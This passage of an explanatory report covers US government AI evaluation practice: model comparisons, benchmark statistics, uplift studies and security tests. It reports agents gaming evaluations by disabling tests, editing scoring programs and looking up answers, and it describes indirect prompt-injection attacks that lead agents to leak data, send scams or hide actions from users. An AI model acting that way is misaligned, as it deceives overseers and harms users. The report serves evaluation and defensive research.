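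| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 75% | 81% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 97% | 99% | 100% |

The mathematics test is now too easy to separate these models. The Chinese models fall much further behind on PortBench, a software test that CAISI keeps secret, than on SWE-Bench Verified, a public one. The developers may have trained their models on public questions or very similar material. But the two tests also require different skills, so the scores alone can't show whether they did.

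None of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried hijacked GLM-5.2, and the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack without an obviously criminal purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

To give the Chinese models a fair chance, CAISI used the developers' recommended settings and checked that it could reproduce some of their published scores. It also used Z.ai's instructions for mathematics problems when testing GLM-5.2, and scores were 5–10% lower without them.

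Z.ai released a more capable model, GLM-5.3, on August 14, 2026. The company held back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai wrote on the model's download page, *GLM-5.3*, that its hacking ability had grown faster than expected and its scores on attack-building benchmarks had more than doubled. NIST has since added an entry on GLM-5.3 to its list of updates. In a separate test by the private security firm Irregular, the model completed 3 of 13 complex attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

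Testing an open-weight model without an agreement with its developer has a serious drawback, because the results come after the weights are released. NIST (2026) published its GLM-5.2 results on July 17, a month after Z.ai released the weights. A developer can withdraw or repair an online service, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

#### Objections to the comparisons

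CAISI's 2025 assessment compared DeepSeek's models with four American models, all from OpenAI or Anthropic. It found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. MeriTalk (2025) pointed out that the comparison left out xAI's Grok, which others had found to generate misinformation and hateful language. Grok might not have repeated the same narratives, but its absence makes it harder to draw conclusions about American models in general.

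The choice of which American model to compare also affects findings about price. In 2025, CAISI reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. For its 2026 comparison with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, CAISI explained that it had excluded American models that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per unit of text, which left only OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks that CAISI could compare. The rule is reasonable, but a single American model is a narrow basis for judging which country's AI is cheaper.

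A critic could also suspect CAISI of choosing benchmarks on which Chinese models do badly. CAISI stated in its V4 Pro assessment that it had committed to its benchmarks beforehand and had not selected any because of their results. This is a good answer to the charge of picking results afterward, but it doesn't show that the original set was balanced, and outsiders can't check the secret tests.

The treatment of safeguards is harder to defend as a comparison of products. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI turned off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their abilities and turned them on for the security tests. Each choice makes sense by itself, since CAISI wanted to know both the most a model could do and how well the public version resists misuse. But ordinary customers can't get the version that CAISI used for the ability scores. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without system-level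 safeguards in both cases, reasoning that people would run it that way on their own computers, and acknowledged that Z.ai's online service might give different results.

Official statements about the tests have been less careful than the tests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the 2025 results as proof that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Such statements give readers abroad a reason to suspect the measurements, especially since CAISI also has the job of promoting American AI, but they don't make the measurements wrong.

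### Keeping both the model and the questions secret

When CAISI runs a model on its own servers, the developer never sees the questions. With a closed model, either the company or the testers usually have to accept a risk. A company that hands over its weights risks losing its most valuable property through theft or an employee's carelessness. If the company keeps the weights and the testers send their questions over the internet, it could record the questions and train its next model on them, which would raise that model's score even if it were no more capable. Some questions are also dangerous to disclose, for example if they reveal which steps in making a biological weapon the government worries about most.

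Secrecy may be part of the reason the institutes ran so few tests on Kimi K3 before its weights were available, although they did not give details. It also limits what they publish. The Sonnet report gives the jailbreaks labels such as "Known Attack #1" instead of describing them.

In March 2026, CAISI signed a research agreement (a CRADA) with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes free software for computing with data that its owners don't want to share. According to CAISI's *Announcement* (2026), the two will study ways to evaluate AI when the data, the model or the benchmark must stay confidential. They will use PySyft, OpenMined's main software, and later developments of it. The announcement sets out these aims but no procedure. With the way PySyft usually works, an evaluation would probably go roughly like this:

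1. The company keeps its model on a server that it controls, and gives the testers a harmless substitute that accepts the same kinds of requests.
2. The testers write a program that asks the questions and marks the answers, and try it out on the substitute.
3. They submit the program to the company, which checks that it won't copy the weights or extract other secrets.
4. The server runs the approved program on the real model.
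5. The testers receive only the results that both sides agreed to release, such as the share of correct answers.

These steps protect the model much better than they protect the questions, because the company could read the questions when it checks the program. One way to hide the questions too would be to use a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. The testers would send encrypted questions that only the enclave could decrypt. The company would then have to approve a program without seeing everything in it, so both sides would need to agree in advance on what the program may do and what may leave the enclave.

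So far, the agreement shows that CAISI considers the problem worth researching. When CAISI announced the project, it did not report any completed evaluation or say that a developer of leading models had agreed to take part. The first uses may not involve unreleased models. The announcement also discusses access to sensitive real-world data, and gives AI's effect on workers' productivity as an example of what the research could help measure.

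The method would also have to work for more than simple question-and-answer tests. An agent may take hundreds of steps in a hacking test, and a red team chooses each new attack after seeing how the last one failed. In 2024 the testers found faults in their own tests by reading through what the models had done. With only a score, they might have mistaken a broken test for a weak model. But the more testers can see of what a model does, the more a company may worry about what they could learn from it.

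## How an evaluation is designed and its results analysed

Once testers have access to a model, they have to decide what to ask it, how to mark the answers and how much to conclude from the score. In January 2026, CAISI published draft guidance on these decisions, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2), drawing on its work with leading American developers. The guidance covers agents as well as chatbots, and NIST intends it mainly for technical staff at organizations that build, deploy or independently test AI systems.

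### From the objective to the report

Suppose an insurance company is considering an email agent to sort incoming complaints into folders. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that CAISI asks evaluators to record how they will use the result and which ability they mean to measure. Before testing the agent, the company might write that it will measure how well the agent chooses the right folder and use the result to decide whether a person has to check the sorting. An average score may be enough if a person will check every message, but if nobody will, the company also needs to know how bad the worst mistakes are.

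Next, the company needs a benchmark. CAISI wants evaluators to note whether a benchmark measures the ability directly or only a proxy for it. A public reading-comprehension test would be a proxy, because an agent could understand a complaint and still not know which department handles water damage. The company might do better building its own test from old complaints that experienced staff have already sorted. Automated benchmarks suit tasks like this one, which are clearly structured, have checkable answers and change little over time. They are less useful for judging whether an apology sounds sincere or how well people and the agent work together. NIST's ARIA program studies the latter partly through field testing.

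The company then sets the *protocol*, which includes the wording of the prompt, the tools the agent may use, and the limits on time, text and money for each task. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that CAISI gives four principles for these choices: results should be comparable between models, results should apply to real use, costs should stay under control, and each model should have a chance to perform well.

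These principles can conflict. A prompt that suits one model may hold another back, so giving every model the same prompt can make a comparison less fair. GLM-5.2 did worse at mathematics when CAISI left out the developer's instructions. Budgets also matter, since many models score higher when they reason for longer. If a company gives one model a larger budget than another, the difference in their scores may be due more to the budgets than to the models. Internet access matters too, because an agent might need it for real work but could also use it to look up the answers.

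Before the full run, evaluators should look for bugs and for mistakes in the answer key. The agent might choose the right folder but get no credit because the scoring program requires a capital letter. When Princeton's researchers removed tasks with known grading errors from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, almost every agent scored better at predicting its own success, because the faulty key had penalized agents for being confident about correct answers.

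Scoring is simple when a program can compare the agent's folder with the right one. Evaluators often use another AI model to grade written replies. UK AISI warned that, in some studies, these graders favored longer answers and answers from models in their own family. Evaluators can have people grade a sample of the replies to see how often the AI grader disagrees with them. UK AISI has also proposed a statistical method that estimates the grader's quality and the tested model's performance at the same time.

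In the analysis, CAISI wants evaluators to give a margin of uncertainty with each score and to consider publishing results for individual questions. It describes releasing transcripts (full records of what an agent did) as an emerging practice. Evaluators should also limit their claims to what they tested. The insurance company could report that the agent correctly sorted 70% of a set of old complaints with a particular prompt and budget, but it couldn't conclude from this that the agent is ready to run the complaints department.

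### What commenters asked CAISI to change

CAISI took comments on its draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, until March 31, 2026, but said it didn't plan to publish them. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell what AI companies asked for, unless the companies released their own comments. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, left agent tests out of its own best-practice document and referred readers to NIST AI 800-2 and several other sources instead. NIST still hadn't listed a final version of the guidance among its AI news by early December.

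The Princeton researchers argued that the draft pays too much attention to accuracy and too little to reliability. They had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but reliability improved only slightly. Agents often gave different results when they repeated a task, and some failed when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning. The researchers called these findings preliminary because they had used only a few benchmarks.

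AI systems with the same average score can differ in how predictably they fail. Suppose two email agents each sort 70% of complaints correctly. One always fails on complaints with scanned attachments, so the company can send those to a person. The other fails on different complaints each time, so the company can't know which ones to check.

The researchers therefore wanted NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement, whereas CAISI had presented the number of attempts per question mostly as a trade-off between cost and certainty. They also asked for tests with reworded prompts and faulty tools, reports on the worst failures as well as the average, and checks on whether an agent knows when it is likely to fail. They considered transcripts essential for judging an agent's safety. When they read transcripts from τ-bench, they had found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common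 violations, which the final scores didn't show.

There is a strong case for repeating tests on agents that will work unsupervised, but repeating every test would be expensive. The Princeton team ran each task five times, which costs about five times as much as running it once. A buyer who wants a rough comparison of ten chatbots may reasonably prefer to spend the money on a wider range of questions.

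Other commenters focused more on who uses the results. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), from a little-known organization, pointed out that insurers, regulators and certification bodies increasingly rely on evaluations, and asked for guidance that accounts for these non-technical readers. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil rights groups praised NIST's attempt to make evaluations more valid and reproducible, and urged it to strengthen and expand the work.

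### Accuracy on a benchmark and beyond it

A margin of uncertainty only makes sense if evaluators know what quantity they are estimating. A second NIST publication from early 2026, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the particular questions in a benchmark. *Generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on the whole population of similar questions, including those not in the benchmark.

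A driving test is similar. An examiner can be fairly sure how well someone drives one route, especially after watching them drive it ten times, but is less sure how they would drive on other roads. Watching them repeat the same route doesn't help much with that.

#### A worked example

In this invented example, a model answers 50 questions ten times each. Each time, it has a 90% chance of being right on the 25 easy questions and a 50% chance on the 25 hard ones. Its overall accuracy is the average of the two, 70%.

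The *standard error* is the typical distance between a measured score and the true value. To find it, one first works out the variance, a measure of how much results scatter, and then takes the square root. For benchmark accuracy, the 50 questions stay the same, so the only source of scatter is luck in the answers:

1. One answer with a probability *p* of being right has a variance of *p* × (1 − *p*). This is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for an easy question and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for a hard one.
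2. Averaging ten answers to the same question divides the variance by ten, giving 0.009 and 0.025.
3. Half of the questions are of each kind, so the average is (0.009 + 0.025) / 2 = 0.017.
4. Averaging over 50 questions divides this by 50, giving 0.00034.
5. The square root is about 0.018, so the standard error is 1.8 percentage points.

Estimates of generalized accuracy also vary with the choice of questions. If the 50 questions are a random sample from a large population of half easy and half hard questions, another sample might contain 30 easy ones, and the model would probably score higher.

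1. Each kind of question is 20 points away from the average of 70%, so the variance between questions is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.
2. Adding the luck in the answers gives 0.04 + 0.017 = 0.057.
3. Dividing by 50 questions gives 0.00114.
4. The square root is about 0.034, so the standard error is 3.4 points.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score, so it runs from roughly 66% to 74% for this benchmark, but from roughly 63% to 77% for similar questions in general.

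#### Ranking two models

Suppose a second model scores 76% on the same benchmark and has the same standard errors. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is about 1.4 times that of one score, or 2.6 points for this benchmark and 4.8 points for the wider population.

As a rule of thumb, a difference is convincing if it is at least twice its standard error. That threshold is about 5 points for the benchmark and over 9 for the wider population, so the six-point lead is convincing only for the benchmark. An evaluator could say that the second model is better at these 50 questions, but not yet that it is better at questions of this kind. In a summary of the research, NIST noted that some pairs of real models also differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

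The calculation for the wider population is too cautious in one respect, because both models answered the same questions and an unusually easy sample would have helped them both. Comparing them question by question accounts for this. If the second model were about six points better on every question, the effect of an easy or hard sample would cancel out, and the standard error of the difference would fall back to about 2.6 points. But if it were much better on some questions and worse on others, the measured difference would still depend on which questions were sampled.

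The same example shows how best to spend a testing budget:

| Invented test | Total answers | Standard error, this benchmark | Standard error, similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 questions, 10 attempts each | 500 | 1.8 points | 3.4 points |
| 50 questions, 100 attempts each | 5,000 | 0.6 points | 2.9 points |
| 500 questions, 1 attempt each | 500 | 1.8 points | 2.0 points |

Ten times as many attempts at the same questions would hardly improve the estimate of how well the model does on similar questions. Using 500 different questions would improve it a lot at no extra running cost, although someone would have to write them. But one attempt per question wouldn't show whether the model answers consistently, which was the Princeton researchers' concern. Evaluators with a fixed budget have to decide whether they care more about a better estimate or about measuring consistency.

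An evaluator can also understate the uncertainty by treating 500 answers to 50 questions as answers to 500 different questions. The standard error for similar questions would then appear to be 2.0 points instead of 3.4, and small leads would look more meaningful than they are.

### A statistical model of questions and answers

Keller and colleagues recommend considering a *generalized linear mixed model* (GLMM) for this kind of analysis. Other fields use these models widely, but AI evaluators rarely do. In its simplest form, the model is:

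log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = aᵢ + bⱼ

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *i* stands for one of the AI models and *j* for one of the questions.
- pᵢⱼ is the probability that model *i* answers question *j* correctly.
- pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ) is the odds of a correct answer. A probability of 90% gives odds of 9, for example, and 50% gives odds of 1. The natural logarithm of this number, log, is called the log-odds.
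- aᵢ is the model effect, which is higher for a more capable model.
- bⱼ is the question effect, which is positive for an easy question and negative for a hard one. It is "random" because the evaluator treats the questions as a sample from a larger population, in which the effects follow a bell curve with an average of zero.

The first model in the invented example has log-odds of about 2.2 on easy questions and 0 on hard ones, so its model effect is 1.1 and the question effects are +1.1 and −1.1. A more capable model, with an effect of 1.6, has a 62% chance of success on hard questions, compared with 50% for the first model, but only 94% on easy ones, compared with 90%. The gain is smaller on easy questions because a model that is nearly always right has little room to improve. The equation uses log-odds because adding a fixed number of percentage points could push a probability above 100%.

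The model effect is measured in log-odds, not accuracy. An effect of 1.1 corresponds to a 75% chance of success on a question of average difficulty, but the first model's accuracy is only 70%. To get generalized accuracy, the evaluator has to convert the log-odds to a probability for each level of difficulty and then average the probabilities.

Military testers use the same simple form of mixed-effects model when a system performs better on some days than on others. Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* explains that the model lets them account for differences between days and draw conclusions that apply beyond the few days of testing. In an AI benchmark, the model handles differences between questions in the same way.

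Keller and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on the results of 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. It gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to ordinary averaging, usually with narrower confidence intervals. It also estimated question difficulty. Among the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, those on chemistry were particularly hard for the models. The difficulty labels assigned by the question writers were a poor guide to which questions were hard for the models, perhaps because people and AI models struggle with different questions or because the labels were inaccurate.

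The method can also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question, which average scores don't show. Some of the models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of tasks, one with word problems about simple tables and one on whether arguments were logically valid. Their results varied more from question to question on the table problems, but on the logic problems they were more likely to get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

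The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. The simplest statistical model assumes that a question that is easy for one AI model is relatively easy for all of them. This could be wrong if one developer's training data included the answers to some of the questions. Question difficulty may not follow a bell curve either, and it doesn't in the invented example, which has only two levels of difficulty. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions against their data, and the checks may reveal faults in the benchmark. They need to report which statistical model they used so that readers can judge whether the extra precision is real.

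### Agents that cheat

No statistical analysis can make a test result valid if the model cheated to get it. In December 2025, CAISI reported that agents had cheated in its own evaluations of programming and hacking. CAISI counts it as cheating when a model exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators built it, in a way that makes the result invalid. The model doesn't have to break an explicit rule or understand that it is doing something wrong.

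NIST divides the cases into *solution contamination*, where the model finds information that gives away the answer, and *grader gaming*, where it takes advantage of a weakness in the scoring. These are the rates that CAISI found in its past evaluations:

| Benchmark | What agents did | Runs that succeeded through cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | At least 0.3% |
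| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | Looked up or installed newer versions of the code | At least 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | Disabled checks in order to pass the tests | At least 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (attacking known flaws) | Crashed the server without using the flaw | At least 4.8% |

Most of these rates are too low to affect a score much. The last one is more serious, because a lead of almost five points could disappear if one model had cheated and its competitor hadn't. It is also debatable whether crashing the server was cheating. The agents overloaded it with a generic denial-of-service attack, which might be enough for a real criminal who wanted to shut down a website. But CAISI was testing whether the agents could exploit a particular flaw, and these runs didn't show whether they could.

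Other evaluators had found similar behavior. In NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?*, CAISI cites the testing organization METR, which saw models modify the programs that scored them. Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. Their performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, the website that hosted many of the benchmarks. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic created versions of common benchmarks that were impossible to solve honestly. Some leading models cheated on most of the tasks, and the more capable models generally cheated more. The low cheating rates CAISI found in 2025 may therefore not hold for newer models.

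#### How CAISI found the cases

CAISI built a tool that uses AI models to review transcripts. Reading every transcript would have taken too long, and occasional spot checks could easily miss something that happens in one run out of a thousand. NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how the staff developed the tool.

CAISI staff began with deliberately suspicious AI reviewers, which flagged any internet search and any successful solution that differed from the expected one. Staff then read the flagged passages, separated real cheating from false alarms, and made the reviewers' instructions more precise. They also had several AI models review the same transcripts, and where these disagreed, staff often found a rule that needed to be clearer. In the final version, CAISI combined the judgments of several reviewers to reduce the influence of any one reviewer's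 mistakes.

The reviewers became much more accurate when CAISI gave them the intended solution. Without it, they often mistook a clever but legitimate solution for cheating, because organizers of hacking contests hide the answers in many strange places. They also did better with examples of what to flag and what to ignore. But the tool could still miss cases, so CAISI presents its rates as minimums.

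#### What testers should change

Testers can turn off internet access to prevent cheating, but this can make a test less realistic because a programmer or hacker would normally be able to install software and read documentation. CAISI ran its programming tests fully offline but let agents in hacking tests install packages and visit approved websites. Testers can also delete old files that reveal the solution, stop agents from editing the scoring program, and add hidden checks that an agent can't prepare for.

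CAISI found that some of its rules had been unclear. It hadn't told agents that looking up Cybench walkthroughs was forbidden. On CVE-Bench, it had forbidden them to look up further details of a flaw, which seemed to rule out downloading the program's source code, even though human researchers would often do this. Under the new rules, agents may inspect the source code but may not search for ready-made attacks, and they fail if they crash the server without using the flaw. Clear rules make comparisons fairer, because a model that interprets unclear instructions strictly may score lower than one that interprets them loosely.

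Testers also have to enforce the rules. If violations are rare, they can find the affected runs afterward and discard them. If violations are common, CAISI suggests adding an AI judge to the scoring system to automatically mark those runs as failures.

CAISI would also like benchmark designers to state which tools and websites agents may use. It had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and discovered this only by reading their transcripts. Publishing transcripts helps outsiders notice such differences, but it can also reveal the questions and answers to future models. As a compromise, evaluators can publish transcripts for a representative sample of tasks and keep the rest secret.

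### Measuring what AI adds to human ability

A benchmark measures what a model can do by itself, but governments often want to know what people can do with its help. A chatbot might answer difficult questions about viruses correctly and still be of little use to a beginner who doesn't know what to ask. Another might do poorly on the questions but help the beginner in other ways, such as by spotting mistakes in a plan.

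*Uplift studies* measure this help, usually through randomized controlled trials. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that these studies increasingly inform decisions about safety and model release. CAISSI's November draft guidance on uplift studies, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST SP 2400-801), is open for comment to NIST until February 22, 2027.

#### Comparison groups

In the simplest design, researchers randomly assign people to two groups and give both the same task, but let only one group use the AI system. People who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or more motivated than people who don't. Random assignment should roughly balance out such differences if the study is large enough.

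The researchers also have to decide what the comparison group may use. If its members have no internet access, the measured benefit of the AI includes help they could have got from a search engine. To learn what a new model adds, the researchers should usually let both groups use the internet. They might also include a third group with an older AI model, because a criminal who couldn't use the new model would probably use that one. This choice can change the result, because a new model could be much more helpful than a search engine but add almost nothing to what last year's models could do.

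#### Participants and outcomes

Who should take part depends on the research question. A study of whether AI could turn a beginner into a threat requires people without training in the field, while a study of whether it speeds up professionals requires professionals, who are expensive and harder to recruit. Results from one group may not apply to the other. People also differ in how well they use AI, so an hour of practice before the study could change the outcome.

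Because researchers can't ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, they can use a harmless task that requires similar skills, such as growing a safe microbe, or ask for a written plan that experts then assess. A written plan is cheaper, but someone may write a good plan and fail in the laboratory. Possible outcomes include whether participants finish, how long they take and how many serious errors they make. Researchers should choose the main outcome in advance. Otherwise they could try ten and report the one with the most striking result. The experts who assess the work shouldn't know which group it came from.

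These studies need many participants. Suppose 100 people work with AI and 100 without it, and 30 in the first group succeed compared with 20 in the second. The estimated uplift is 10 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 22 points, so the result is consistent with the AI making no difference or more than doubling the success rate. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would be roughly 6 to 14 points. Running a benchmark on more questions takes some computing time, but finding another 1,800 volunteers for a laboratory study may be impossible.

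#### What can go wrong

Participants don't always follow the rules. Someone in the comparison group might use a chatbot at home or read an AI-written summary at the top of a search page, which would make the uplift look smaller than it is. Someone in the AI group might ignore the chatbot. If researchers exclude everyone who broke the rules, they lose the balance that random assignment gave them, because those people may differ from the other participants.

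Participants who drop out cause a similar problem. Many researchers check only whether the two groups lost the same share of participants. In a review of 96 field experiments, 79% of those that lost more than 1% of their participants reported this test (Cilliers, 2026, *You are not testing for attrition correctly*). But the result can be biased even when dropout rates are equal, and unequal rates don't always cause bias.

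For example, suppose 30 out of 100 people in each group would succeed if everyone stayed, so the AI makes no difference. In the AI group, 20 people who would have failed get frustrated and leave, and 30 of the remaining 80 succeed, or 37.5%. In the group without AI, 20 people also leave, but 10 of them are skilled people who got bored and would have succeeded. Only 20 of the remaining 80 succeed, or 25%. The AI seems to raise the success rate by 12.5 percentage points, even though the dropout rates are identical.

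Even a well-run study may provide little evidence about other situations. Volunteers with a week to complete a task may give up sooner than a determined attacker with a year. The result also depends on whether participants use the public product or a version without safeguards, as it does in other tests of dangerous abilities.

Uplift studies also take much longer than benchmarks. A laboratory study may need months for recruitment, training and the experiment, and the developer may have released a better model by the time the results are ready. Evaluators with only a few weeks before a release will probably have to rely on benchmarks and expert judgment, and use the slower studies to check how well these methods predict what people can do.

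## Security tests of AI agents and safeguards

Security testers need new attacks because developers train their models to resist known ones, whereas tests of a model's abilities can often reuse old questions. NIST's AI center and its partners have mainly tested whether an outsider can take control of an AI agent by planting instructions in the material it reads, and whether a model's own user can get past its safeguards.

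### How outsiders hijack an agent

Suppose someone asks an email agent to summarize the morning's messages. One message is a newsletter from a garden center, with a line near the bottom telling AI assistants to add the tulip sale to the reader's calendar. If the agent adds the entry, which the user didn't request, the garden center has hijacked the agent. This is called *indirect prompt injection*. It is "indirect" because the attacker leaves text where the agent will find it and never talks to the agent. An unwanted calendar entry is harmless, but the same weakness could let a stranger obtain last month's invoices.

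The weakness arises because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the newsletter all reach the model as parts of a single input, and the model can't reliably tell which parts are instructions it should follow. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes this as a new version of an old computer security problem, in which software fails to separate trusted instructions from outside data. Developers can't just make agents ignore every instruction they read, because a user may ask an agent to do what a colleague's email requests.

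### What a hijacking test consists of

A widely used set of hijacking tests is AgentDojo, which researchers at the Swiss university ETH Zurich released in 2024. It simulates an office with email, a calendar and stored files, as well as a bank, a travel-booking service and the messaging program Slack. The original version had 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases, according to *AgentDojo* (2024). Each test case has four parts:

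- The *user task* is what the user legitimately wants, such as a summary of the morning's messages.
- The *injection task* is the attacker's goal, such as the calendar entry.
- The planted text contains the attacker's instructions. It sits where an outsider could plausibly put it, for example in the body of an email.
- The scoring programs look at the simulated office or bank after the agent has finished, and check whether it sent an email or moved any money.

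Because these programs check what happened, AgentDojo doesn't need an AI grader. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo can also give the agent the injection task openly, as if the user had asked for it. If the agent can't add a calendar entry even when its user asks, its failure to obey the newsletter doesn't show that it is secure.

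AgentDojo scores usefulness and resistance to attack separately. An agent that refuses to open any email can't be hijacked by email, but it would be of little use. Suppose one agent completes 90 of 100 user tasks and falls for 20 attacks, while another completes 40 and falls for 5. The second is more secure, but a company might still prefer the first and have a person approve its payments. An agent can also complete the user's task and fall for an attack at the same time. It might write an excellent summary but also add the tulip sale to the calendar, as the attacker instructed, and the user probably wouldn't notice anything wrong.

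### US AISI's January 2025 study

In January 2025, US AISI published experiments with agents built on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it had tested before the model's release a few months earlier. Sonnet was one of the best models at resisting AgentDojo's existing attacks.

US AISI staff first spent several days repairing faults in AgentDojo and extending it. They added three new kinds of attack goal: running a program from an untrusted source on the user's computer, sending the user's data in bulk to a stranger, and sending personalized scam emails to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent frequently carried out all three. Other researchers can use the extended version, NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect*.

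US AISI and UK AISI then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on randomly selected user tasks from the simulated office and tested them on tasks they had set aside, so that an attack couldn't score well just by suiting the tasks used to develop it. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in the bank, the travel service and Slack, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the setting.

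Both tests used the same model. The first result made it look fairly secure because nobody had yet tried very hard to attack it. A low attack success rate is therefore hard to trust unless the testers also report how much effort they put into the attacks. But the 81% doesn't predict how often real attacks would succeed, since few attackers have the resources of two government teams.

US AISI also examined five attack goals separately: sending a harmless email to a stranger, running a malicious program, sending a stranger a login code, emailing scam links to the people the user was meeting that day, and stealing and deleting the user's largest files and then demanding a ransom. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely by goal. Running a malicious program was among the worst results because it combined a high success rate with serious consequences. The file theft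 attack succeeded less often, but CAISI recommends taking it seriously because of the damage a single success could do.

#### What 25 attempts add

Because agents' results vary from run to run, an attack that fails once may work on the next try. When US AISI tried each attack on the five goals 25 times and counted it as successful if any attempt worked, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

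That is a big increase, but it is smaller than one might expect. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is easy to calculate if the attempts are independent:

1. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*.
2. The probability that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times, or (1 − *p*)ᵏ.
3. The probability of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

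If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each attempt (*p* = 0.57), the probability of failing all 25 attempts (*k* = 25) would be 0.43²⁵, or less than one in a billion, and practically all attacks would have succeeded at least once. US AISI measured 80%, so the chance of success must have varied widely between attacks, with some failing all 25 times.

The following invented figures have the same two averages as US AISI's results:

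| Invented goal | Success on one attempt | At least one success in 25 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | nearly 100% |
| B | 80% | nearly 100% |
| C | 70% | nearly 100% |
| D | 40% | nearly 100% |
| E | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 57% | 80% |

Goal D looks much safer than goal A after one attempt, but there is almost no difference after 25. A goal with a 10% success rate per attempt would be reached at least once in 25 attempts 93% of the time, compared with 72% for a 5% rate and 22% for a 1% rate. For the average to stay at 80%, some cases must have had a success rate close to zero. The table treats each goal as a single case, but AgentDojo combines each goal with different user tasks, so an attack may have failed only in certain combinations.

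The averages don't show this pattern. If each of the five goals had a 57% success rate on the first attempt, the average would be the same, but persistent attackers would eventually achieve all five. The 80% average is also misleading, because attackers are almost certain to achieve four of the goals in the table, while the fifth is safe. A company that knew which four were at risk could concentrate on those, for example by requiring a person's approval before the agent runs a new program.

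Even goal E is safe only from repeats of the same attack, and real attackers adapt. Researchers have begun to report results that account for this. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), a study of Google's Gemini models and several Chinese ones, the main measure is the share of scenarios in which a given number of attempts all fail, even though the attacker can adapt each one. This is closer to what a defender wants to know, at least where repeated attempts are easy. An attacker can easily send 25 emails, but one who has to break into a website to plant each message may get only one chance.

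### The Gray Swan competitions

Gray Swan, an AI security company, offers prizes to members of the public who break AI agents, because a few specialists can think of only so many attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Zou, Lin and colleagues, reports that participants in the company's spring 2025 competition made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and that most agents failed within 10 to 100 attempts. US AISI joined the competition as a judge, according to Gray Swan (2025). Gray Swan withheld the names of seven models from the published results at the developers' request.

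A second competition, in late 2025, tested only hijacking. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from nine developers. In the 41 scenarios, agents used office and household tools, wrote software or operated a computer through its screen. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. For example, an agent might mark an urgent message about a contract as read, then give the user a summary that looked complete but left the message out. In most scenarios, a program checked what the agent had done and an AI judge checked its reply.

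Participants' attacks succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models weren't reliably more secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored similarly on a test of graduate-level science, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues think a developer's training methods matter more for security than the model's general ability.

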